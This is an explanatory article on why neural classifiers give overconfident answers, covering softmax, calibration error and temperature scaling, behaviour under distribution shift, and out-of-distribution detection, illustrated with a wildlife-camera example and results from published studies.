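# Overconfident neural classifiers and the cost of forcing them to answer

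## What does it mean to force a classifier into an answer?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one category on a fixed list. A spam filter has two categories, while a wildlife camera may have two thousand. Many classifiers of images and text are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples. Along with each label, a network normally returns a number between 0 and 1 that people read as its confidence. A network is overconfident if this number is higher, on average, than the share of its labels that are correct. The problem is worst when the network must return a label for every input. It then gives a label and a number even for a picture of something that isn't on the list, or a picture on which two experts would disagree, and often nothing in the output distinguishes these from easy cases.

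### From a picture to an action

In *Improving Wildlife Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Muthivhi, Gustafsson and colleagues (2025) built a classifier for Africa's "Big Five" (buffalo, elephant, lion, leopard and rhino), which come into conflict with people living near reserves. Someone might point a wildlife camera that uses this kind of network at a jaguar, a spotted cat from the Americas that is not in its training pictures.

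The network turns the pixels into five raw scores, one per species. These are the logits, and they can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then converts them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

Here zᵢ is the logit for class i and n is the number of classes. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the results add up to one. With invented but plausible logits for the jaguar, the sum runs like this:

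| Label | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leopard | 6.0 | 403.4 | 0.963 |
| Lion | 2.5 | 12.2 | 0.029 |
| Buffalo | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.004 |
| Elephant | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.002 |
| Rhino | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.001 |

The network returns the label with the largest probability, so "leopard", and its confidence is that probability, 0.96.

When there are only two outcomes, a network often outputs a single logit z and computes the probability of "yes" with the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). The probability of "no" is the remainder, so a logit of 1.1 gives 0.75 for "yes" and 0.25 for "no". This is the same as softmax with the second logit fixed at zero.

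A classifier's score has no effect until someone chooses a threshold for acting on it. In the spam filter example in Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, an email might score 0.75, and someone has to choose the threshold above which mail goes to the spam folder. That email goes to spam if the threshold is 0.5 but stays in the inbox if it is 0.9. The wildlife camera's score could also trigger an action. Muthivhi and colleagues mention devices that classify an animal and then drive it off with a buzzer or electronic firecrackers. If the threshold for "leopard" is 0.8, the jaguar's "leopard" score is high enough to set off the buzzer.

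### Why "none of these" has no place

The five probabilities add up to one over those five species alone, so 0.96 is at best the probability that the animal is a leopard *given that* it is one of the five. If the animal is a jaguar, that condition is false.

The arithmetic makes this worse in two ways. First, the probabilities must add up to one, so the top probability is at least 0.2 with five classes and at least 0.5 with two. Second, softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Subtracting 10 from every logit in the table lowers leopard from 6 to −4 but doesn't change any of the probabilities, because the common factor exp(−10) cancels. The classifier can therefore output "leopard, 0.96" for a picture that scores badly on all five species.

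Training doesn't fill the gap either. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) points out that a network trained only to tell cats from dogs may confidently mislabel an airplane if the airplane has the features that separate the two animals. The network only needs features that sort the listed classes. Spots are enough to tell a leopard from a lion or a rhino, so nothing in the task rewards the network for learning that a jaguar's rosettes usually have smaller spots inside them.

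One could add a sixth class, "anything else". Li and colleagues call this the most natural fix but show that it works only for some inputs. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the examples of "anything else". The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which are similar to cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to keyboards and porcupines. A sixth class trained on zebras and giraffes therefore might not catch the jaguar.

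A classifier could also have a "reject" output. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes a system that rejects an input when the top probability falls below a cut-off. But a jaguar with a top probability of 0.96 would clear most practical cut-offs.

### Three faults that look like one

The jaguar example has three problems that are easy to confuse: the label is wrong, the confidence is too high, and the decision rule (buzz above 0.8, stay silent below) gives the classifier no way to decline, for instance by sending the picture to a ranger.

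Fixing one of these can leave the others in place. Dividing every logit in the table by 2, a correction called temperature scaling, lowers the confidence from 0.96 to 0.75. The buzzer now stays silent, but the label is still "leopard". Silence is also an answer, because the device has treated the animal as one that needs no response, which may be the worse mistake if the animal is a big cat beside a cattle pen.

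A network that assigns a probability of 0.6 to labels that are right six times in ten is not overconfident, but it is still wrong on four in ten of them. Its probabilities can also be accurate while the system that uses them has no way to decline to answer. *Classification vs. Prediction* (2017), an essay from Vanderbilt University's biostatistics department, criticizes this combination, arguing that a classification is a prediction with a premature decision built in. If a patient's probability of disease is 0.4, a physician may well want another lab test or a biopsy. A yes-or-no label hides that option. It also assumes one view of how bad each kind of mistake is, which the people who use the label may not share. The essay does accept forced choices for tasks like reading printed characters, where one answer is right and repeated attempts give almost the same result. That seems fair for most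 characters, though some are close calls.

"Binary brittleness" is an informal term for the combination of a wrong label, too much confidence in it, and a decision rule that cannot decline to answer.

### What fifty-fifty can mean

The jaguar is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, one of a kind that the training data did not contain. An ambiguous input is a different problem. It is of a familiar kind, but competent people disagree about its label. The example in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) is a handwritten digit somewhere between a 1 and a 7. (Distribution shift is different again: the classes stay the same while the data changes, as with a leopard at night through another make of camera. A right label for that leopard still exists, and one would usually want the network to find it.)

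Suppose a network that sorts 1s from 7s returns probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5. This happens whenever the two logits are equal, whether they are 8 and 8 or −3 and −3. The first pair might come from a pen stroke with features of both digits and the second from a photograph of a shoe, which has features of neither, but their softmax outputs are identical. The shoe could also get a confident answer: if its logits were 4 and −3, the network would label it a "1" with confidence 0.999.

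Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this confusion in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* by adding deliberately ambiguous digits to a standard set of handwritten ones and using pictures of clothing as the OOD inputs. For each input they computed the entropy of the softmax output, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when the classes share it equally. Clear digits had low entropy and ambiguous digits had high entropy, but the entropy of the clothing could be low, high or in between. In a toy experiment with five networks trained on the same data, entropy was reliably high only at the ambiguous points; at the OOD points it could be low or high. High entropy therefore suggests an ambiguous or OOD input, and low entropy suggests a clear or OOD one.

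Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, but using the raw logits instead helped only slightly in one test. Muthivhi and colleagues ran their Big Five classifiers on six other species, including cheetah, giraffe and hippo, and measured how well different scores separated the listed animals from the unlisted ones. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen listed animal gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unlisted one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. With the best of four pretrained networks as the base, the top softmax probability reached 0.744 and the largest raw logit reached 0.750.

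Ambiguous pictures also make uncertainty a less reliable sign that a picture shows an unlisted object. Many pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand categories, show several of the listed objects at once, so more than one label is correct. The training data came from the same collection, yet Li and colleagues found that uncertainty scores separated these ambiguous pictures from pictures of unlisted objects with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

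The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Adding labelled jaguars to the training set largely fixes the jaguar problem, while no number of extra 1s and 7s will settle a digit halfway between them. Researchers call uncertainty that more data can reduce *epistemic* and uncertainty that it can't reduce *aleatoric*. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar distinction between novelty rejection, for inputs too unlike the training data, and ambiguity rejection. Ambiguity rejection is a bit broader than human disagreement, since it also includes cases where the model is too simple to draw the true boundary between classes.

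### When a confidence of 0.9 is honest

Whether a classifier's confidence is too high is usually judged by calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a calibrated network that makes 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, and gets 80 of them right. Formally, a network is calibrated if, for every value p between 0 and 1, predictions made with confidence p are correct with probability p. In this sense, only a group of predictions can be calibrated or miscalibrated.

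Expected calibration error (ECE) boils the comparison down to one number. Sort the predictions into groups, or bins, of similar confidence. For each bin take the gap between its accuracy and its average confidence, ignoring the sign, and then average the gaps with each bin weighted by its size:

ECE = sum over bins of (predictions in bin / all predictions) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Say a network makes ten predictions at 0.9 confidence, of which seven are right, and ten at 0.6, of which six are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.2 in the first bin and 0 in the second. Each bin holds half of the predictions, so ECE = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

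ECE is handy, but it can mislead. If eight of the ten predictions at 0.6 in the example were right instead, the gaps in the two bins would be 0.2 and 0.2, and ECE would be 0.20. With all twenty predictions in one wide bin, the average confidence and the accuracy would both be 0.75, and ECE would be zero, because overconfidence in one half cancels underconfidence in the other. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) discusses this sensitivity to the choice of bins and also describes a model that returns "cat, 0.7" for each of ten pictures, seven of cats, two of dogs and one of a toad. The model's ECE is zero even though it never identifies a dog.

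ECE also doesn't measure how a network handles animals outside its label list, because evaluators normally compute it on test pictures whose true labels are all on the list. A network could have an ECE of zero on a test set of African mammals, which contains no jaguars, and still label a jaguar "leopard" with 0.96 confidence.

### Counting the mistakes after the threshold

Calibration describes the scores. Once a threshold has turned scores into yes or no, people count errors differently. A false positive is a "yes" where the truth is no, such as a buzzer that sounds with no leopard there. A false negative is a "no" where the truth is yes. *Logistic regression and other statistical tools in diagnostic biomarker studies* gives the two standard rates for medical tests, and they carry over directly:

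Sensitivity = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

Specificity = true negatives / (true negatives + false positives)

Sensitivity is the share of leopard pictures that set off the buzzer, and specificity is the share of other pictures that leave it silent. If 100 of 1,000 pictures show a leopard and the buzzer, at a threshold of 0.5, sounds for 90 of them and for 90 of the other 900, sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90. At a threshold of 0.8, it might sound for 70 leopard pictures and 18 others, which raises specificity to 0.98 but lowers sensitivity to 0.70. Raising the threshold leaves the network unchanged and results in fewer false alarms but more missed leopards.

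In this scheme the jaguar at 0.96 counts as a false positive, just like a lion that the network mistook for a leopard. A picture that the system handed to a ranger has no entry, because every case must count as a yes or a no. Evaluators who let a system decline to answer therefore also have to report its coverage, the share of cases that it answered.

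## How well does a network's confidence match its accuracy?

A buzzer threshold of 0.8 makes sense only if about eight in ten pictures that score 0.8 for leopard actually show one. Researchers have tested this match between confidence and accuracy in image classifiers for about a decade, and the results vary by network. Networks from around 2016 were clearly overconfident, while some from around 2022 are underconfident, at least on pictures similar to their training pictures.

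### The 2017 finding and a one-number fix

In the best-known study, from 2017, Guo and colleagues compared a 5-layer LeNet, a design from 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet, a design from 2016. Both classified small colour photographs from CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. This was surprising because Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana had found in 2005 that neural networks were usually well calibrated on two-class tasks.

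Guo and colleagues went on to test 19 pairings of network and dataset, and ECE was typically between 0.04 and 0.10. These are some of their results, before and after they applied temperature scaling:

| Data | Network | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | ResNet, 110 layers | 0.165 | 0.013 |
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet, 5 layers | 0.049 | 0.020 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | ResNet, 110 layers | 0.046 | 0.008 |
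| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | ResNet, 152 layers | 0.055 | 0.019 |
| News articles, 20 topics | Text network, 3 layers | 0.080 | 0.041 |
| Photographed house numbers | ResNet, 152 layers | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Reuters articles, 8 topics | Text network, 3 layers | 0.009 | 0.009 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) was low on house numbers and Reuters articles because the networks got only 2% and 3% of them wrong, so their confidence could not exceed their accuracy by much. Relative to the error rate, ECE was about the same as on the other datasets.

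In the earlier jaguar example, temperature scaling divided the logits by 2, which was an arbitrary choice. In practice, people fit this divisor, the temperature T, on labelled examples that the network did not train on. They choose the T that gives the lowest average penalty, where the penalty for each example is −log(probability of the correct label). The penalty is close to zero when that probability is near one and grows without limit as it approaches zero, so a few confident mistakes can raise the average a lot.

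A hypothetical camera sorts leopards from everything else. Its winning logit is always 3 above the other one, so its confidence is always 0.95, but it is right on only 80% of pictures. Its average penalty is 0.8 × 0.049 + 0.2 × 3.049 = 0.65. Dividing the logits by T = 2.16 shrinks the gap between them to 1.39, which lowers confidence to 0.80 and the penalty to 0.50, the lowest that any T can achieve. The predicted labels do not change, so accuracy stays at 80%. A T below 1 raises confidence, so the method also works on an underconfident network.

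Somewhat surprisingly, one number, the temperature, is enough. Guo and colleagues also tried matrix scaling, which mixes the logits using a full table of fitted weights. On the CIFAR-100 ResNet, it raised ECE from 0.165 to 0.255. With 100 classes, matrix scaling has to fit about 10,000 numbers, and there were only 5,000 images to fit them on. The single temperature did much better, which suggests that most of the miscalibration in these networks was general overconfidence, spread fairly evenly over the classes.

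### What happens when the pictures get worse

Guo and colleagues assumed that later data would be of the same kind as the data used to fit the temperature. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, dropped that assumption. They corrupted the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test pictures in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five intensities each. Every picture still belonged to one of the classes the network could choose from, so this is distribution shift, and ideally confidence would fall along with accuracy.

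When the images were corrupted, confidence didn't fall as far as accuracy. A plain ResNet had a median expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.127 over the corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, and 0.288 or more on the worst quarter of them. Temperature scaling, fitted on clean images, lowered those figures to 0.049 and 0.180, but 0.180 is still worse than any ECE in the table above. Averaging the probabilities of ten separately trained networks (an ensemble) did better, with 0.037 and 0.110.

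On one dataset, temperature scaling made calibration worse. Ovadia and colleagues trained a network on 37 million examples to predict whether people would click on an advertisement, then replaced some of the category values in the test data with random ones, to roughly imitate how categories appear and disappear over time. The median ECE was 0.097 without temperature scaling and 0.113 with it.

Temperature scaling can become inaccurate when conditions change. After scaling, the leopard camera's confidence is 0.80, which matches its accuracy on clear pictures. If fog cuts its accuracy to 60% but hardly changes the gap between its logits, the camera will be overconfident by almost 0.20, because the fitted temperature stays the same.

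### Newer designs did better

Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues measured 180 image classifiers in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) and concluded that there was no general trend for newer or more accurate networks to be worse calibrated. Two of the newest designs, the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, were among the best calibrated, and their calibration worsened more slowly as the images became more corrupted. Neither design relies on convolutions, the small filters that slide across an image and that almost all earlier image networks used.

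Within most families of networks, the larger ones were slightly worse calibrated on clean ImageNet pictures but usually better calibrated on heavily corrupted ones, especially after temperature scaling. Most of the networks were still slightly overconfident on clean pictures, though less so than earlier networks, and they became more overconfident as the pictures differed more from the training data.

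### Some networks are now underconfident

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that the mismatch between confidence and accuracy changed direction between older and newer networks. They tested one trained network from each of six designs: three older (ResNet, Vision Transformer and Swin Transformer) and three newer (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA). The newer designs date from around 2022, so they are not the latest. All three newer networks had trained first on a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes and then on the usual 1,000.

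On ordinary ImageNet pictures, the newer networks were more accurate but worse calibrated, and their confidence was too low. ConvNeXt was right on 86.2% of the pictures with an ECE of 0.094, while the Vision Transformer was right on 81.8% with an ECE of 0.038. If ConvNeXt was underconfident in every bin, its average confidence was about 0.77.

This was easy to correct. Temperature scaling, which fits a single number, reduced the calibration error of ConvNeXt from 0.094 to 0.016 and that of the Vision Transformer from 0.038 to 0.021, leaving ConvNeXt, the newer network, slightly ahead. It barely helped Swin Transformer. Hekler and colleagues suggest that underconfidence may even be an advantage in medicine, where caution is often preferable. That may be true, but a hospital that sends every case with confidence below 0.8 to a doctor would be sending many that the network had classified correctly.

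They then tested the same networks on 97 shifted versions of ImageNet. Of these, 95 came from 19 kinds of corruption at five severities. The other two were sets of real photographs. ImageNet-V2 is a fresh sample collected by the original method, and ImageNet-A is 7,500 pictures chosen because a ResNet gets them wrong. As Ovadia and colleagues would have predicted, the older networks' ECE rose on ImageNet-V2, by between 0.016 and 0.051. The newer networks' ECE fell there, by between 0.022 and 0.037. It also fell as the artificial corruption became more severe, even though accuracy was dropping.

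### Is that better calibration, or two errors cancelling?

Falling ECE on worse pictures sounds like good news, but much of it could be arithmetic. Say a network has an accuracy of 0.86 and an average confidence of 0.77. On blurred pictures its accuracy drops to 0.75 and its confidence to 0.74. The gap has shrunk from 0.09 to 0.01 because accuracy fell past a confidence that was too low to begin with. (The numbers for the blurred pictures are invented.)

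Minderer and colleagues had already described this effect in the EfficientNet-NoisyStudent family of networks, which was underconfident on clean pictures and had a lower ECE on corrupted ones. They argued that such networks are tuned for a high level of shift and are worse calibrated when there is little or none. After they corrected the underconfidence with temperature scaling, the family's ECE rose with corruption, as it did for the other families.

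Hekler and colleagues accept that the initial underconfidence offsets part of the shift, and their recalibration results fit that explanation. Correcting an underconfident network raises its confidence, which removes the offset. For EVA at the two highest severities, temperature scaling left ECE 0.018 and 0.034 higher than no correction, and the more elaborate methods also made calibration worse. Recalibration hurt EVA even on ImageNet-V2. It helped ConvNeXt on ImageNet-V2 but hurt it on ImageNet-A.

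Cancelling errors don't explain everything. On the real shifted photographs, the newer networks still had a lower ECE than the older ones after recalibration, and shift raised their confidence relative to their accuracy by less. So the newer networks seem to handle shift better, though the improvement is smaller than the falling ECE suggests.

The best temperature depends on how unfamiliar the incoming pictures will be, which is hard to know before deploying a network. Hekler and colleagues recommend ConvNeXt with a simple correction such as temperature scaling. That seems reasonable where the pictures will stay close to the ones used for fitting, but riskier elsewhere, given the results on ImageNet-A.

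### Medical pictures change the ranking

ImageNet is an unusual test. It has over a million training pictures, and the newer networks had seen many millions of similar ones. A hospital may have a few thousand scans and two possible diagnoses. Hekler and colleagues therefore took ResNet, the Vision Transformer, ConvNeXt and BEiT, all pretrained on ImageNet, and trained them further on four medical collections:

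| Collection | Pictures | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | 780 | Benign or malignant |
| Children's chest X-rays | 5,586 | Pneumonia or not |
| Skin lesions | 10,015 | Seven types |
| Retinal scans | 109,309 | Four classes |

The two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers on all four. Minderer and colleagues found nearly the opposite on ImageNet, where networks without convolutions did best. Hekler and colleagues think convolutions suit medical images because the useful signs are often small local patterns, but they did not test this.

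Hekler and colleagues also corrupted the skin pictures in 15 ways, including some that occur in clinics, like black corners or characters printed on the image. The ECE of all four networks rose along with their error rate, even ConvNeXt's, which had fallen on ImageNet as the pictures got worse. ConvNeXt still had the lowest ECE. Because the network designs were the same in both tests, they attribute the ImageNet pattern to the training, especially pretraining on huge numbers of similar pictures. This is plausible, but they didn't vary the training to check it.

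The breast ultrasound result deserves less weight than the others. Even if all 780 pictures had been available for testing, each of the 15 bins would have held only 52. In a bin that small, a perfectly calibrated network that is right 80% of the time would have a measured accuracy that differs from the true value by about 0.04 on average, and ECE would count this difference as miscalibration.

### A median confidence of 0.99999

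A July 2026 measurement seems to support the older view. In *ADS-C*, Ullah and Khojasteh (2026) studied how to stop competitors from copying a classifier through its published probabilities, and also recorded their own classifiers' confidence. The median top probability exceeded 0.99999 for a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. It was 0.994 for a ResNet on CIFAR-100 and 0.9996 for one on the 200-class Tiny-ImageNet. They describe well-trained classifiers as severely overconfident.

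The CIFAR-10 network's median confidence of above 0.99999 doesn't by itself show that the network is overconfident, because the median doesn't measure accuracy or how confident the network was on the less confident half of the test pictures. The network was right on about 92.7% of all the test pictures. If it was right on all of the more confident half, it was right on about 85% of the rest. If its average confidence on the rest was also 0.85, its confidence would match its accuracy in both halves, with the same median.

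Judging by other results in the same work, this network was likely overconfident, as Guo and colleagues' ResNets were. On nine pictures in ten, the top logit was at least 3.9 above the second, which makes the top label at least about 50 times as probable as the runner-up. If the runner-up gets nearly all of the remaining probability, confidence on those pictures was at least 0.98. Even if confidence was only 0.5 on the last tenth, the average would be about 0.932, slightly above the accuracy of 0.927. The true average was probably higher. Both studies used the same kind of network on the same kind of small photographs, so this result is little evidence about ConvNeXt.

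### How far to trust a single ECE

Many of these comparisons rely on differences in ECE. Another weakness of ECE, besides the wide bins discussed earlier, is that it doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.443 for an overconfident model with a mean confidence of 0.999 and an accuracy of 55.6%. It reports nearly the same ECE, 0.431, for an underconfident model, tested on other data, that was right 92.2% of the time with confidence mostly between 0.37 and 0.63.

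Narrow bins also make ECE less reliable. With 100 pictures in a bin, a perfectly calibrated network that is right on 80% of them will show an average gap of about 0.03 by chance. At 95% accuracy, the average gap is below 0.02. ECE ignores the sign of each gap, so these chance gaps add up instead of canceling out, and the total is larger for the less accurate network. Minderer and colleagues found that this can reverse a conclusion. In one set of ResNets, after temperature scaling, the more accurate networks looked better or worse calibrated depending on the number of bins.

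This does not explain Hekler and colleagues' main ImageNet result, a difference of 0.056 between ConvNeXt and the Vision Transformer. They sorted about 45,000 test pictures into 15 bins, or 3,000 per bin, and with that many pictures luck contributes well under 0.01. The pattern also held with 25 and 50 bins.

An average over all pictures can also hide opposite errors in different groups. The leopard camera had a confidence of 0.95 and was right on 80% of pictures. Suppose it took equal numbers of pictures by day and by night, and was right on 95% of the daytime ones and 65% of the night-time ones. Temperature scaling gives every picture a confidence of 0.80, and ECE falls from 0.15 to zero. But the daytime confidence, which was correct before, is now too low by 0.15. The night-time confidence is still too high by 0.15, so a rancher who cares mostly about night-time pictures has gained less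 than the fall in ECE suggests.

Models outside classification can be overconfident too. *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2026) reports that seven models that reconstruct 3D scenes from images were overconfident wherever the data allowed a check. A correction with two fitted constants removed most of the overconfidence across a dataset as a whole, but it was not reliable for individual scenes.

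Researchers can guard against some of these problems by using the Brier score, which also rewards telling cases apart. It is the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the actual outcomes, so a perfect score is zero. About a quarter of the examples in the advertising data were clicks. A program that returned 0.25 for every advertisement would have an ECE of zero, like the model that always answered "cat, 0.7", but its Brier score would be 0.19. A program that could pick out the likely clicks would score lower. Minderer and colleagues report that their main findings hold under the Brier score, as do Hekler and colleagues.

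### Which networks the claim fits

Convolutional networks from about 2016 are generally overconfident on familiar pictures, and even more so on corrupted ones. ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA are not overconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The evidence for this exception comes from three trained networks and one family of pictures, and the medical results show that it may not hold for smaller, more specialised datasets.

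A different version of the claim has held up better, namely that accuracy falls faster than confidence as pictures move away from the training data. Ovadia and colleagues, Minderer and colleagues, and Hekler and colleagues all found this in both old and new designs. Whether a network ends up overconfident then depends on how its confidence compared with its accuracy before the shift, and on how far the pictures have moved. ConvNeXt was so underconfident at the start that it stayed underconfident even under severe shift, while the older networks went from overconfident to extremely overconfident.

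These comparisons leave out inputs like the jaguar. Most also treat one label per picture as the truth, which is doubtful when people disagree about the label. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) reports severe overconfidence on sentence pairs whose labels are disputed.

Anyone deploying a classifier should therefore first measure whether it is overconfident or underconfident on images like those it will classify. If someone assumed ConvNeXt was overconfident and raised its confidence threshold from 0.8 to 0.95 as a precaution, most of the extra answers they rejected would be correct.

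## What do networks answer when the input belongs to none of their classes?

Networks often label inputs that belong to none of their classes with high confidence, but on average that confidence is a little lower than on familiar inputs. Since 2016 researchers have used this difference to flag inputs that fit no class. The method catches many of them but also misses many, especially those that resemble one of the network's classes.

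### Pictures made to fool a network

The most extreme results come from pictures that researchers made on purpose. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used an evolutionary algorithm that started from random pictures and made small random changes to them. It ran each changed picture through a trained network, which stayed the same throughout. For each class, the algorithm kept the picture that had received the highest confidence so far.

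In one version the algorithm changed every pixel separately, which produced pictures like television static. In the other it evolved small formulas that compute a pixel's colour from its position, which produced regular patterns with stripes and repeated shapes. Nguyen and colleagues tried both on LeNet, trained on handwritten digits, and on AlexNet, trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs:

| Network | Pictures | Generations | Median confidence |
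|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Static | 200 | 0.9999 |
| LeNet | Patterns | 200 | 0.9999 |
| AlexNet | Static | 20,000 | 0.216 |
| AlexNet | Patterns | 5,000 | 0.881 |

Static was much less effective against AlexNet, but for 45 of the 1,000 classes the algorithm still found pictures that the network assigned to the class with at least 0.99 confidence.

Many of the patterns contained a feature or two of the class in question, which may help explain why they fooled the network. The "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "starfish" had orange on blue. Red stitching on white is enough to separate a baseball from the other 999 classes, just as spots are enough to separate a leopard from a lion. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a classifier divides up all possible pictures, so the region it assigns to a class can be far larger than the part that real examples occupy, and a picture deep inside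 the "baseball" region can be nothing like a baseball.

Nguyen and colleagues also retrained the networks with the fooling pictures as an extra class. For AlexNet, the median confidence of newly evolved patterns fell from 0.881 to 0.117. For LeNet, the algorithm still found new pictures with 0.9999 confidence after 15 rounds of retraining. They suspect that the patterns are easier to tell apart from photographs than from digits.

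These experiments show that someone with access to a network's output can find images that belong to none of its classes but that it still classifies with high confidence. They did not measure how often a wildlife camera would capture such images.

### A confident answer from 51 pixels

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) blanked out most of the pixels in photographs from CIFAR-10, which are 32 pixels square. They repeatedly removed the pixel that mattered least to the network's confidence in its label, until only 5% of the pixels were left, or about 51 of 1,024.

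What remains looks like scattered coloured dots to a person. Four people labelled 100 such pictures and got 19.2% right on average, where guessing would give 10%. An 18-layer ResNet trained on full pictures got 94.8% right on the dots and 95.2% on full pictures, and its confidence was slightly higher on the dots. Carter and colleagues use the term overinterpretation for cases where a network's strong evidence for a class comes from parts of a picture that mean nothing to people.

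The same thing happened on ImageNet, where the Inception v3 network needed only about 9% of a picture's pixels, on average, to reach a confidence of 0.9. Those pixels were often outside the object. For a pizza they were mostly on the edge of the plate and the table, and for a traffic light they were in the sky.

The result depends heavily on which pixels are kept. On a random 5% of the pixels, the ResNet's accuracy fell to 10%, the level of chance. A second ResNet, trained from a different random start, got only 25.8% right on the pixels selected with the first. So the result doesn't mean that a network can classify a picture from any 5% of its pixels.

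Carter and colleagues also trained new networks on only the selected dots, and these reached 95.0% accuracy on dots from test pictures. They conclude that the dots are real statistical patterns in the data. Carter calls overinterpretation "a dataset problem" in MIT EECS's *Nonsense can make sense to machine-learning models*. That may be right, but the 95.0% is weaker evidence than it looks. The first network's confidence determined which dots were kept, so their positions could reveal its answer, and a new network could learn to infer the answer from them. Networks trained and tested on random dots avoid this problem, and they reached 51.3%. That is still far above guessing, so a few dozen pixels carry real information about the class.

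### Useless as a probability, useful for sorting

Evolved patterns and selected dots are both products of a search. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, instead gave networks unlisted inputs that nobody had tuned to fool them, such as pictures from other collections and random noise. They recorded the top softmax probability for each input and computed the AUROC, the chance that a familiar input outscores an unlisted one:

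| Training data | Unlisted inputs | Mean confidence on them | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Printed characters | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Handwritten digits | Random noise | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-100 | Random noise | 0.77 | 0.88 |

A confidence of 0.91 that random noise is a particular digit makes no sense as a probability. Confidence still separated noise from real digits with an AUROC of 0.90, because it was usually even higher on real digits. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore proposed flagging every input whose top softmax probability is below some threshold. Researchers still use this method as the baseline for new detectors.

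AUROC summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds, but anyone running a camera has to pick one. So researchers also report the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, or FPR95. They set the threshold so that 95% of inputs from the network's classes pass, then measure the share of other inputs that also pass. Lower is better, and a detector that guesses at random would score 95%.

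Suppose a camera takes 20 pictures of listed animals and 10 of unlisted ones, with these confidences:

| Confidence | Listed animals | Unlisted animals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.85 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.55 | 1 | 0 |

There are 20 × 10 = 200 ways to pair a listed animal with an unlisted one. The ten listed animals at 0.99 score higher than all ten unlisted ones, which gives 100 pairs. The nine at 0.85 score higher than only the six unlisted animals at 0.60, which adds 54, and the one at 0.55 scores higher than none. The AUROC is therefore 154/200 = 0.77. For FPR95, 19 of the 20 listed animals must pass, so the threshold is 0.85. Four of the ten unlisted animals also pass, so FPR95 is 40%.

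FPR95 depends heavily on the few listed animals with the lowest scores. If one of the nine at 0.85 had scored 0.55 instead, the threshold would have to drop to 0.55 and every unlisted animal would pass. FPR95 would rise from 40% to 100%, while AUROC would fall only from 0.77 to 0.74.

### A new dog breed and a page of text

A detector's performance also depends on what it has to detect. *OpenOOD* (2022), a widely used benchmark, separates near from far out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. Near OOD inputs belong to new classes but otherwise look like the training data, while far OOD inputs also look obviously different. For a network trained to name dog breeds, a photograph of a breed that isn't on the list is near OOD, and a scanned page of text is far OOD.

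The near case is usually harder because the new breed has the same fur, ears and muzzle as the breeds on the list, so the network may treat it as an ordinary example of one of them. Li and colleagues showed this with a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks. It classified 95% of test pictures correctly, but its internal features for dogs overlapped almost completely with those for cats. A detector based on those features had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

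The same pattern appears with text. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a network to label parts of speech in the *Wall Street Journal* and used the softmax detector to separate newspaper text from other writing. The AUROC was 0.80 for tweets but only 0.61 for blogs, which are closer in style to newspaper text. The network's mean confidence on the blogs was 0.93.

Far inputs are not always easier to detect, however. In *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), an updated version of the benchmark, the softmax detector did slightly worse on far inputs than on near ones when the network had trained on CIFAR-100. A breed classifier can also confidently assign a page of text to some breed, since ordinary training does little to limit confidence on inputs unlike the training data.

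### How good detectors are now

These are the AUROCs of the softmax detector in *OpenOOD v1.5*, which researchers still use for comparison in 2026:

| Training data | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.880 | 0.907 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.803 | 0.778 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 0.833 | 0.901 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.760 | 0.852 |

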